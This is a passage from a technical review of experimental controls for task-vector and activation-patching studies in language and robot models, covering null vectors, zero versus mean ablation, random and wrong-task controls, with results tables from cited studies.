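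Instructions that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" showed a clear rise at layer 15. The curve for "edit" and "describe" was roughly flat. This could mean that the vector has no effect at any layer, or that tasks in the group peak at different layers and the peaks are lost in the average. Using one layer for every task may also have hidden some vectors that work at other layers.

The vector worked well for short, uniform operations. The patched model turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", and labelled "World Cup football results" as sports. When the task was to categorise a banana, a pen and a shark, the patched model only listed the three words in different orders, whereas with examples the model named a category for each. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, which suggests that the vector often conveys the kind of answer to give but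 not how to find it.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks need several vectors, one for each subtask. To test this, they asked the model to turn a description of a car into a structured record with three fields, for colour, city and model. The classic method injected one vector at the arrow before the record. The alternative took activations from the record in the last donor example and injected each at the matching token of the new record, just before the model had to produce a field name or a value. These are the average probabilities of the correct next token over 100 descriptions:

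| Next token | No patch | One vector at the arrow | Matching subtask vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector made almost no difference. The rise for the field names is weak evidence of a subtask representation, because the names are the same in every record and the donor's activation may simply contain the next word. The values are better evidence, because copying the donor's answer would be wrong when, for example, the donor's car is green and the recipient's is red. The probability of the right colour still rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

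The comparison still gives the subtask vectors an advantage, since the model received each of them right before the token that counted, while the single vector went in several tokens earlier. One prompt that the researchers show in detail suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation, because an activation from the punctuation after "color" restored the colour, but activations from the same punctuation after "city" and "model" did not. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern at commas, where a vector helped with the next answer but hardly at all with later ones.

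### A small replication on Gemma 3

*Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (Loos, 2026) repeated part of Li and colleagues' study, using Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Loos overwrote the activation at the final prompt token, always at the middle layer. With eight examples in the donor prompt, patched accuracy was 74–115% of few-shot accuracy on language tasks such as antonyms, synonyms and translation, but only 15–28% on algorithmic tasks such as counting and reversing lists.

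The difference between the two groups is large and agrees with the original finding, but the individual percentages are imprecise because each task had only 20 test items. If a model got 13 right with examples and 15 right with the patch, the ratio would be 115%, though the scores differ by only two answers. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

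Loos calls these ratios recovery, but they don't account for the zero-shot baseline, and neither does the 80–90% that Hendel and colleagues reported. The models could therefore achieve some of the 15–28% on algorithmic tasks without any vector.

The fixed layer could also have lowered the algorithmic scores. Variengien and Winsor found that pattern copying had an earlier best layer than other tasks in most models, so the middle layer might suit translation but not list operations. The fixed layer can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues searched for the best layer on each task and still recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on counting. Loos gives both the fixed layer and the smaller models as possible reasons why the scores were lower than in the original study. Testing each layer with a few hundred queries per task would take little compute on models of this size,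 and would show how much of the shortfall comes from the choice of layer.

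## Null-vector controls

Suppose that injecting the antonym vector at a good layer, found by a layer sweep, raises accuracy from 10% to 70% (made-up figures). Some of those 60 points may come from the disturbance alone. To find out, the researcher injects a null vector at the same position, layer and strength. If accuracy stays at 10%, the rise depends on what the task vector contains. If the null vector also gives 70%, the experiment is no evidence that the task vector carries the task.

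A null vector that disrupts the model's computation makes this test too easy, because the model will score near zero and almost any task vector will look good by comparison. The best null vectors resemble the task vector in everything except the task.

### An unsettled term

"Null vector" has no standard definition in work on task vectors. In linear algebra it means the zero vector. Todd and colleagues refer to "uninformative" prompts, and Cheng and Zhang refer to baseline controls. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and written instructions, uses "null injection" to mean injecting activations from a run with the correct instruction into a run with no instruction. "Null" here describes the run that receives the activations. This is almost the opposite of a control, and is equivalent to injecting a task vector into a zero-shot prompt.

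It's also unclear what an empty vector would be. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a transformer "has no null value for a component's output", so a researcher who removes an output has to put something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a formal criterion. They call a replacement a total ablation if its value $A$ is statistically independent of the input $X$:

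$$A \perp X$$

The null vector in an injection experiment has to lack information about the *task*. Lacking information about the recipient's query is not enough. Zeros, an average activation and an activation from a randomly chosen prompt all lack that information, but so does a task vector from a donor run with a dummy query.

### Four ways to build one

Each null vector keeps some of what the task vector contains, and tests whether the part it keeps is enough to produce the effect.

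| Null vector | What it keeps | What a low score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros, by overwriting | Nothing | Deleting the old activation is enough |
| Mean over many other tasks | What few-shot prompts share, such as the expectation of a short answer | The shared content is enough |
| Activation from a prompt with shuffled labels | The format and the kinds of word in the examples | Format and vocabulary are enough |
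| Activation from a zero-shot prompt with another query | The format of a single question | Swapping in another query's activation is enough |

A null vector made by averaging vectors from several tasks should leave out the tested task. For example, if the tested task is antonyms and the average includes it among five tasks, a fifth of the null vector comes from antonym prompts. Averaging also shortens the vector, because parts that differ between tasks partly cancel. If the method adds the vector, a shorter null vector is a weaker injection, so the researcher should rescale it to the length of the task vector.

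If a researcher makes a null vector by randomly shuffling the outputs within a prompt, one pair on average ends up correct again, however many examples there are. With two examples, half of all shuffles change nothing. It's better to choose an arrangement in which every pair is wrong. Even then the model can guess some tasks, so the researcher should report how well it does on the shuffled prompts. If it does well, the activations from those prompts probably contain some information about the task and make a poor null vector.

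Unrelated text, such as a sentence from an encyclopedia, is a safer source of null vectors in this respect. But it lacks the question format, so a low score could just mean that the vector needs that format. Ending the text with "A:" keeps the final token the same and removes part of this difference.

A zero-shot donor needs a query that differs from the recipient's. If both runs use "Q: wide / A:", overwriting the recipient's activation with the donor's changes nothing. If the donor uses "early" instead, the patch replaces information about "wide" with information about "early", as a task vector with a dummy query also does. This null vector therefore measures how much swapping the query helps or hurts performance on its own. When the method adds a full residual-stream activation, the null vector also tests whether doubling the content that every final colon shares has an effect.

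A null vector should be built the same way as the task vector. If a function vector is the sum of ten heads' mean outputs over 100 prompts, the null vector should be the sum of the same ten heads' mean outputs over 100 prompts with shuffled labels. A single activation copied from the residual stream would differ from the function vector in size and composition as well as in task.

### Adding zeros and overwriting with zeros

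Adding zeros changes nothing at any strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot 0 = h$$

Adding a vector of zeros should give exactly the same output as the unpatched run. If it doesn't, there is a bug, such as code that overwrites the activation instead of adding to it, or that changes the numerical precision. The test can't catch a wrong patching position, since adding zeros there changes nothing either. It also tests only the code, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that injecting some other vector would be harmless.

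Overwriting with zeros sets $h' = 0$ and deletes everything the position held, but the position doesn't stay empty for long. Many recent models, including the Llama family, begin the next layer with this normalisation:

$$n = g \odot \frac{h'}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i'^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $g$ holds learned scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $h'$ is zero, $n$ is zero too.

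Each attention head then multiplies $n$ by a matrix to get a query vector $q$, which is also zero (not to be confused with the query in the prompt). The head scores each visible position $j$ by the product of $q$ with that position's key vector $k_j$, so every score is zero. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, gives all $N$ visible positions the same weight:

$$c_j = \frac{e^0}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^0} = \frac{1}{N}$$

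The head's output is a plain average over everything it can see:

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_O W_V\, n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$. The patched position itself contributes zero.

Every head in that layer weights all the tokens equally, whatever it normally attends to. In "Q: wide / A:", which has six tokens, "wide" gets a weight of one sixth. Because the old stream is gone, the MLP receives only the sum of these averages, a blurred summary of the prompt, after a normalisation scales it back up to an ordinary size.

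This refilling matters most when the recipient prompt contains few-shot examples. After its activation is overwritten with zeros, the colon receives a little information from "cold" and "short", each with a weight of 1/22, and heads in later layers may be able to attend to the examples again. A correct answer could therefore mean that the model has rebuilt the task information, so it wouldn't show that the original activation lacked it.

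The same null vector has different effects in different models because their bias terms differ. GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia add a learned vector after normalising, so an activation of zeros becomes that vector, and the attention scores are no longer equal. Qwen2.5 has biases in the attention layer itself.

Zeros give a useful test of the patching position in one case. In a model without biases, overwriting the final token's hidden state with zeros after the top layer, but before the last normalisation, gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Any other result means that the patch was not applied where intended.

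### Zero, mean and resampled replacement

Researchers who remove parts of a network have compared replacement activations more closely than researchers who inject task vectors have. They mostly replace a part's activation with zeros, its mean over many inputs, or a resampled activation from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean "slightly more principled" than zeros because zero has no special meaning for an activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same objection to its own use of zeros and repeats its main experiments with means.

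*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an attention head's output on input $x$ into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over a reference set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is the variation specific to this one. Replacing the output with zeros removes both parts, whereas replacing it with the mean removes only $\delta(x)$. The study uses zeros deliberately, as an aggressive test of what happens when heads are completely off. For a task vector, the equivalent of $\mu$ is the part that vectors for many tasks share. Comparing the task vector with zeros credits the task with this shared part, and comparing it with the mean does not.

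A second objection is that zeros are unlike any activation the model normally produces, and can do damage beyond removing information. Zhang and Nanda found this kind of damage when they added random noise in GPT-2 small. Certain heads in that model copy the right name into sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. With noise added to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered only about half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas the same repair recovered all of it when the researchers swapped one name for the other instead of adding noise. So the noise had also broken the mechanism that uses the information. Zhang and Nanda didn't test zeros, but they say the concern applies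 to any intervention that produces unnatural activations, including ablations.

Li and Janson measured how large such side effects can be. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement inserts misleading information or puts the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. They used gradient descent to look for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant contains no information about the input, so any harm beyond this minimum from zeros, the mean or a resampled activation must come from spoofing.

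On the name task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did far less damage than the usual replacements. For the median component, its damage was 33.0% of the damage from the mean, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zeros. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeros came from the replacement itself. Resampling did more damage than the mean, even though resampled activations are natural. An activation from another sentence can carry a definite wrong name, while the mean is less specific.

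The best constant would make a poor null vector, however, because Li and Janson choose it to keep the model's output close to that of the unpatched model. In a few-shot antonym prompt, the unpatched model mostly outputs correct antonyms, so the search could produce a trained task vector. In a zero-shot prompt, the search would tend to find a vector that changes the output as little as possible. That vector would score low by design, so its score would not show whether a disturbance alone produces antonyms.

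The most dramatic failure of zeros comes from image models. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied register tokens, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. They overwrote these tokens after every layer from the first one on. In the small version of a model called DINOv3, the results were:

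| Replacement for the registers | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Mean activation | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Noise with matching mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The model needs something plausible in the registers, but on these tests it hardly matters which image it comes from. Testing only zeros would have suggested instead that the registers hold vital information about the image. The replacements other than zeros could still expose a real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its mean, classification fell to 0.1%, just as it did with zeros. Zeros in the registers also changed attention in the last layer far more than the mean did. Repeating the overwrite in every layer probably made the effect larger than a single injection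 would.

Not every comparison shows such a gap. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by about 41% when the heads' activations were replaced with zeros and 36% when they were replaced with means, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the effects of the two replacements in several model families, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. It links the high correlations to mean activations near zero. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the study used one mean for all units in all layers. When that mean is almost zero, the two replacements are almost the same, even if individual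 units have means far from zero.

The choice of replacement can matter much more in some experiments than in others. In *Through the Looking Glass*, results for the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points when the study removed the components it had identified as important for a prediction. When it instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled activations. The figure for zeros is misleadingly high because zeroing also removed components that normally push against the right answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looked for backup heads that take over when other heads fail, found that the method of analysis matters too. A simple ranking by the effect of removing one head at a time scored between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The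 study's own ranking, which accounts for the backups, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements tested.

Most of these experiments replace the outputs of a few heads or units and leave the rest of the residual stream intact. Overwriting a whole position with zeros is a more drastic intervention, so the cases where zeros and means gave similar results are weak evidence that they would do so for task vectors. It seems best to use the mean over other tasks, or activations from carefully chosen prompts, as the main null vectors, and zeros as a supplementary check.

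The prompt used to produce the null vector determines what the comparison measures. Comparing a task vector with a null vector from a shuffled-label prompt excludes most of the effect of the format, while comparing it with one from a zero-shot prompt includes the effect of everything the examples supply.

### Three uninformative instructions

Shuffling labels only works if the prompt has labels. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, needed another solution because they built function vectors from written instructions such as "Create an opposing term". As in the original method, they had to score each head by how much its output helped the model on an uninformative prompt. They tried three kinds of replacement for the instruction:

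| Baseline | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | Choose each token so that its probability, given the ones before it, is close to that of the matching token in the instruction | "Success bearings line example" |
| Real text | Take the start of a Wikipedia passage with similar length and probability | "Based in Toledo ," |
| Another task's instruction | Choose one with similar length and probability | "Change to past state" |

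Matching the baseline text to the real instruction in length and probability makes the comparison fairer. If the instruction had four common words and the baseline had twenty rare ones, a head could score well because the texts differed in length or predictability. The researchers computed the probabilities of about 65,000 passages under each model. For each instruction, they then drew up at least 100 candidates of about the right length and chose those with probabilities closest to the instruction's.

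Davidson and colleagues tested 50 tasks and found that the three baselines selected similar sets of heads, so they averaged the scores over all three. They still think that one baseline differs in kind from the others. An instruction for another task also indicates that there is a task to do, so comparing against it should pick out what is specific to the tested task. Random tokens and encyclopedia text lack this "task-ness", so comparing against them may also pick out heads that represent the presence of any task. A mean over other tasks differs from an activation from unrelated text in the same way.

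Instructions for other tasks can still reveal information about the tested task, though. One of the baselines for "Spanish equivalent for this English term" was "Convert English term to German equivalent", which gives away everything except the target language. Another task asked the model to select the word in a list that was not a noun, and its baselines included "Find the odd one out among these words". Matching on length and probability does not prevent this. Experimenters who use such baselines should read the selected instructions and discard close relatives of the tested task.

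In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. When the researchers built vectors from unrelated or low-scoring heads instead, accuracy was no better than without a vector. They had selected 20 heads for instructions and 20 for examples, and the two sets shared seven heads in the two 3B Llama models and four in the two 8B models.

Another of their controls shows why a null vector has to match the task vector in strength. Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually beat adding either alone. In some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger injection rather than from different information in the two vectors. A null vector much shorter than the task vector would hide this kind of effect.

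Davidson and colleagues used their baselines to choose heads, and did not inject activations from them as null vectors. A researcher could extend the work by averaging each selected head's outputs on the uninformative instructions, summing these averages across heads, and adding the result to a zero-shot prompt. Comparing all three versions would show how much of an instruction vector's effect comes from the presence of some task and how much from the particular task.

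### Reading the two scores together

A task vector and a null vector can each score high or low on the tested task, and the interpretation of the two scores depends on the recipient. In a zero-shot recipient, "high" means well above the unpatched score. In a recipient with examples of the tested task, the unpatched score is already high, so "high" means that accuracy stayed high after the patch. The table assumes that the method overwrites the recipient's activation.

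| Task vector | Null vector | Zero-shot recipient | Recipient with examples of the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The effect depends on something the task vector has and the null vector lacks | The model needs something at this position that only the task vector supplies |
| High | High | The disturbance, or content that both vectors share, is enough | The model doesn't need the old activation, or can rebuild it from the examples |
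| Low | Low | The vector doesn't work at this position, layer and strength | Overwriting does damage whichever vector goes in, perhaps by deleting information about the query |
| Low | High | The null vector may contain the task, or the code may have swapped the two | The task vector interferes, perhaps by carrying the donor's answer |

The head patches in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* are a good example of the first row. They raised zero-shot accuracy on the ABA pattern to 56%, while patching randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit gave less than 1%. With the same zero-shot prompt, the model also continued with A or B depending on the donor's pattern, which a general disturbance could not explain.

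In a few-shot recipient, where the antonym examples are still in the prompt, a high/high result such as 90% accuracy with both vectors does not show that the task vector does anything. Cheng and Zhang's test with zeros is an example of a null vector leaving accuracy high, in this case at 100%. A few-shot recipient also leaves little room for improvement. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, overwriting the final arrow raised accuracy by 32 to 71 points across five groups of tasks when the recipient had no examples, but by only 1 to 8 points when it had four. A null vector is more informative in a few-shot recipient when it lowers accuracy, because the drop shows that the patch removed something the model needed.

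If the recipient's examples show a different task, the zero-shot interpretations mostly apply, but a low score may also mean that the model followed the examples. Counting how often it gives the correct answer for the recipient's own task distinguishes this from a patch that broke the model. With a zero-shot recipient, reading some of the outputs shows whether the model still works. A null run is a fair comparison if it continues with a sensible definition of "wide", but not if it produces strings of punctuation.

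A score well above zero can still be low. On Zheng and colleagues' string-labelling task, the global task vector scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Suppose that a null vector from unrelated text made the model write ordinary words instead of the labels, and so scored 0%. The task vector would look effective by comparison, even though it had supplied only the two labels and no rule for choosing between them. A null vector from shuffled-label prompts would probably also score about 50%, showing that the task vector had no advantage over a control that supplied only the labels.

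Different null vectors often give different scores, and the differences can help show what the task vector carries. Suppose the unpatched antonym prompt scores 10%, a zero-shot null 12%, the mean over other tasks 35%, a shuffled-label null 45% and the task vector 70% (again made-up figures). Content common to few-shot prompts would then be enough to reach 35%, and the format and vocabulary of antonym prompts enough to reach 45%. Only the last 25 points would be evidence that the vector carries the antonym rule. They could underestimate the rule's contribution, since shuffled examples can reveal part of it, but attributing the full 60-point gain over the unpatched prompt to the rule would clearly be wrong.

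## Random, wrong-task and shuffled controls

Besides null vectors, a researcher can inject random numbers, another task's vector, or the right vector in the wrong place. These controls work on the same principle as null vectors, but share different properties with the task vector.

| Control | How to build it | What it holds fixed | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Draw random entries and rescale | Length | Whether any realistic activation would work |
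| Covariance-matched random vector | Draw from a distribution fitted to real activations | The directions in which activations usually vary | Whether any real few-shot activation would work |
| Another task's vector | Repeat the extraction with another task's examples | The method, and whatever all few-shot prompts share | Whether the vector carries the rule or only the kind of answer |
| Right vector, wrong position | Inject the same vector at another token | The vector itself | Whether anything injected there could reach the answer |
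| Same structure, other content | Keep the template and change the words | Format and token count | Which part of the changed content mattered |
| Unrelated attention heads | Patch the same number of other heads | Head count, donor and position | Whether any heads with equally large outputs would work |

### Random vectors of equal length

To build the simplest control, draw each entry of a vector $z$ from a normal distribution with mean zero, then rescale $z$ to the length of the task vector $v$:

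$$r = \|v\|\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

The control vector has to be the same length as the task vector, whether the method adds or overwrites. When a method adds, a shorter control is a weaker injection, and strength alone can affect the result, as it did when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. When a method overwrites, normalisation removes most of the difference in length from the next layer's input, but the difference remains in the residual stream. Later layers add outputs of roughly their usual size, which would soon outweigh a patch that is ten times too short and hardly change one that is ten times too long.

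A random vector of the right length still doesn't resemble a real activation. Real activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas a random vector spreads its length roughly evenly across all of them. If 10 of 4,096 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in real activations, for example, those ten would get only about 0.2% of the random vector's squared length. The random vector is also almost at right angles to the task vector, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

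The model may barely react to such a vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, express this with a formula for small injections. If $v$ has length 1 and the researcher adds it at strength $c$, the next-token probabilities change by about

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $F$ is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Matching the length fixes $c$ but not $v^\top F v$. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled the real vector and every control until each changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. This is a fairer comparison, but it only works for methods that add.

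A steering vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from going along with users' false claims moved the score by 4.23. 320 random directions moved it by 1.12 on average, so disturbance alone accounted for about a quarter of the effect. Random combinations of the eight directions in which activations vary most had larger effects, with a 95th percentile of 3.84 compared with 2.35 for fully random directions. No random vector of either kind moved the score as much as the real one.

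In other experiments, disturbance alone has almost no effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors moved the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average and random vectors of equal length moved it by 0.001. A random vector can also push the score below that of the unpatched model, so the unpatched score belongs in the comparison too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* added a function vector for the ABB pattern at 25 times its original length, which raised zero-shot accuracy from 11% to 88.5%, while a random vector of that length lowered it to 0.5%.

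Even if a task vector clearly outperforms random directions, this doesn't show that it is the only direction that works. Luo and colleagues found that the real vector did better than unrelated directions, but vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to it still had 73% of its effect.

Five random vectors are probably enough to estimate an average. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five with fixed seeds, and its main result ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them. But showing that a task vector beats 99% of random vectors takes hundreds of draws.

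### Matching the covariance of real activations

A closer imitation has the same mean and covariance as real activations. The researcher records activations at the final prompt token in the chosen layer, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, finds a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = \Sigma$, and draws

$$x = \mu + Lz$$

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimated the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations. A few hundred prompts would be far too few for a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, because random vectors drawn using those estimates would not vary in most directions.

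A method that overwrites the activation can use $x$ directly, but one that adds to it should take the difference between two draws, which cancels the mean, and rescale it to the task vector's length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) proposed such differences in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* because an earlier baseline had subtracted the recipient's own activation from the random one, which by itself made the baseline change the output more. In the middle of GPT-2 small, their covariance-matched differences changed predictions more than fully random vectors of equal length did, and almost as much as differences between two real activations.

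Lee and Heimersheim note that real activations are probably more clustered than a normal distribution. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for the same task lie close together, so a random draw from a normal distribution will often land between these clusters and resemble a blend of tasks more than any one task.

### Random directions in a robot's controller

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* used a random-vector control on π0.5, a robot controller. The researchers recorded activations while the robot did one task, then used them to replace the activations in two layers while the robot faced another task's scene. The robot followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of episodes.

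The control replaced each recorded activation with a random direction of the same length. In 50 episodes, 22% of the movement patterns resembled the recorded task, 42% resembled the task that belonged to the scene, and the rest were ambiguous. None of the episodes succeeded. In a second run of 200 episodes, the movements were closer to the recorded task 45.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Success on the scene's own task fell from 95% to 30% in one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another. The random vectors disrupted the robot's behaviour without making it do the recorded task.

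The result also held on a physical robot arm. Injecting recorded activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. Injecting random directions produced it in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials, respectively.

The recorded activations were unusual for the scene. The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction in units of its normal spread. In one layer, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for ordinary ones. The researchers report that random directions lie at least as far out, so being unusual can't explain why the robot switched tasks. One weakness is that the control drew a new random direction at every step, whereas recorded activations probably change more smoothly. This jitter may have caused some of the damage. Keeping one random direction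 for a whole episode would test that.

### Keeping the structure and changing the content

When a control keeps the prompt's template but changes its words, the expected score depends on whether the rule also changes. A vector that carries the rule should still work if the donor prompt follows the same rule with different words.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tested this on the ABA and ABB patterns. The shuffled-token donor followed the recipient's rule but shared no words with it. The study used this donor only for the "induction heads", the group that continues the pattern. The last column gives the control with an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. Each accuracy comes from 200 prompts:

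| Model, pattern and examples in recipient | Unpatched | Induction heads, shared words | Induction heads, other words | All circuit heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA, none | 1% | 31% | 23% | 56% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA, none | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 72% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B, ABB, none | 2.5% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA, one | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54% | 87.5% | 9% |
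| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA, one | 59.5% | 83% | 83% | 94.5% | 66.5% |

In Llama, changing the words made almost no difference, so these heads seem to carry the rule separately from the words. In Gemma and Qwen, the patch lost only part of its effect, which suggests that the heads carry both the rule and information about specific words.

The patch should fail if the content that the activation is supposed to carry also changes. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used this kind of control with prompts that redefine a familiar word. For example, a prompt states that "small" means "big" in a game and then asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the word's ordinary meaning favours "tiny". Wang copied activations at the defined word, its new meaning and the later query from a run in which a neutral word replaced "small".

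In five models, this restored 92–106% of the lost preference for the right answer. Wang then ran 50 controls per model, each using activations from a different item in the same template. Their average recovery ranged from −0.58 to −4.16 across models, and even the best single control was below zero, so matching the template and position was not enough to restore the preference. Replacing only the activation at the new meaning with one from another item also reduced recovery in all 142 cases.

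Wang points out a gap in these controls. The other items mostly had different answers too, so an activation from the word "cold" may have failed because it didn't contain "big". A donor with the same answer but a different definition would help distinguish the effect of the word itself from the effect of its link to the definition.

Wang also scored the two candidate answers separately. The score of the familiar wrong answer, "tiny", fell after every kind of patch, including the failed ones. Someone who measured only this drop would have counted the controls as successes.

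### Shuffled controls that still carry the task

Shuffling can leave more of the original vector than expected. Luo and colleagues built their steering vector by averaging the differences $d_i$ between activations from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one control, they gave each difference a random sign before averaging. The differences then mostly cancel, but rescaling restores the small remainder to full strength. If every difference pointed the same way, the control would be either the real vector or its exact opposite.

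With $u$ as the direction of the real vector, the spread of the cosine between control and real vector is roughly

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

where rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs doesn't appear, so collecting more of them won't fix the problem. The formula gave 0.61 in their experiment, close to the measured 0.58. About a quarter of the 320 controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.8. Shuffled labels don't always cause this trouble, since such controls stayed near zero in *How Far Can You Steer?*

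Computing the cosine similarity between a control and the task vector takes no extra model runs. For full residual-stream activations, the researcher should first subtract the average activation, because the activations at any two final colons have a lot in common.

A shuffled control can also preserve the task information it is meant to remove. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaying the recorded steps in order produced the recorded task's movements in 54 of 54 episodes for each of three versions of π0.5. Replaying them in random order still produced those movements in 38 to 45 of 54 episodes, compared with 1 of 54 with no injection. Presumably each step carries information about the task, so the shuffle removed only the order.

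### Unrelated heads and wrong positions

Patching an equal number of random heads tests whether the effect depends on which heads are selected. In the table above, patching random heads had little effect on zero-shot prompts, but with one example in the prompt, it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 16.5% to 9%.

Heads also differ in how much they write to the residual stream. If the selected heads have large outputs and the random ones have small outputs, the comparison confounds content with size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) controls for this by selecting heads only by the size of their average output. On the task of naming capitals, vectors from these heads did not succeed at any strength, even though five or six of the ten heads also appeared in a set chosen for task-specific output. This is a stricter control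 than random heads, and a better one when output sizes vary widely.

The wrong-position control injects the same vector at a different position. In the antonym experiment, the researcher could inject it at "Q" instead of the final colon. A low score would show that the position matters, but not that the vector is special, since it might be that no vector injected at "Q" can affect the answer. A high score wouldn't count against the vector either, since Li and colleagues' vectors worked at several positions in Qwen3.

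Overwriting "wide" would remove the query, so no vector could produce "narrow" reliably. Incomplete patches can also do damage. When Wang patched the correct activations into only one of the three positions, recovery ranged from −3.33 to 0.35.

### Another task's vector and the double result

Of these controls, another task's vector most closely resembles the tested vector. It comes from the same extraction method, kind of prompt and token, so its size and direction are realistic. Injecting it should make the model do the other task instead of the tested one.

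Suppose a researcher extracts vectors for antonyms and synonyms and injects each into the same zero-shot prompts. For "wide", the two correct answers would be "narrow" and "broad". With made-up figures, a good result would be:

| Vector injected | Antonym answers | Synonym answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% |
| Antonym vector | 70% | 5% |
| Synonym vector | 6% | 60% |
| Random vector of equal length | 7% | 6% |

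Generic disturbance can't easily produce this pattern. Suppose the two vectors carried no task information and only disturbed the model, one more strongly than the other. If disturbance helped with both tasks, the stronger vector would score higher on both. If it hurt both, neither vector would beat the unpatched score. If it helped with antonyms and hurt synonyms, no vector could raise synonyms above 8%. Disturbance could produce the pattern only if it helped at one strength and hurt at another, which is another reason to match the vectors' lengths.

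In a zero-shot recipient, the tested task's score starts low, so the relevant drop is from 70% with the right vector to 6% with the wrong one. In a recipient with antonym examples, the synonym vector should lower antonym accuracy from a high level and raise synonym accuracy. Hendel and colleagues ran a similar test with competing examples, but reported only the rise in accuracy on the injected task.

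The robot experiment comes close to showing that recorded activations can both disrupt one task and induce another. They cut success on the scene's own task to 2.6% and produced the other task's movements almost every time, whereas random directions lowered success without producing those movements. The evidence that the other task was induced is limited to the similarity of the movements, because the robot was in the wrong scene to complete that task.

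In another experiment, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared random and wrong-task vectors directly. The researchers replaced the robot's instruction with meaningless filler and added a vector derived from the true instruction. These are the numbers of episodes in which three models completed the chosen task:

| Vector added | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 |
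| Chosen task | 113 of 150 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 |
| Random, equal length | 6 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 |
| Another task | 2 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 |

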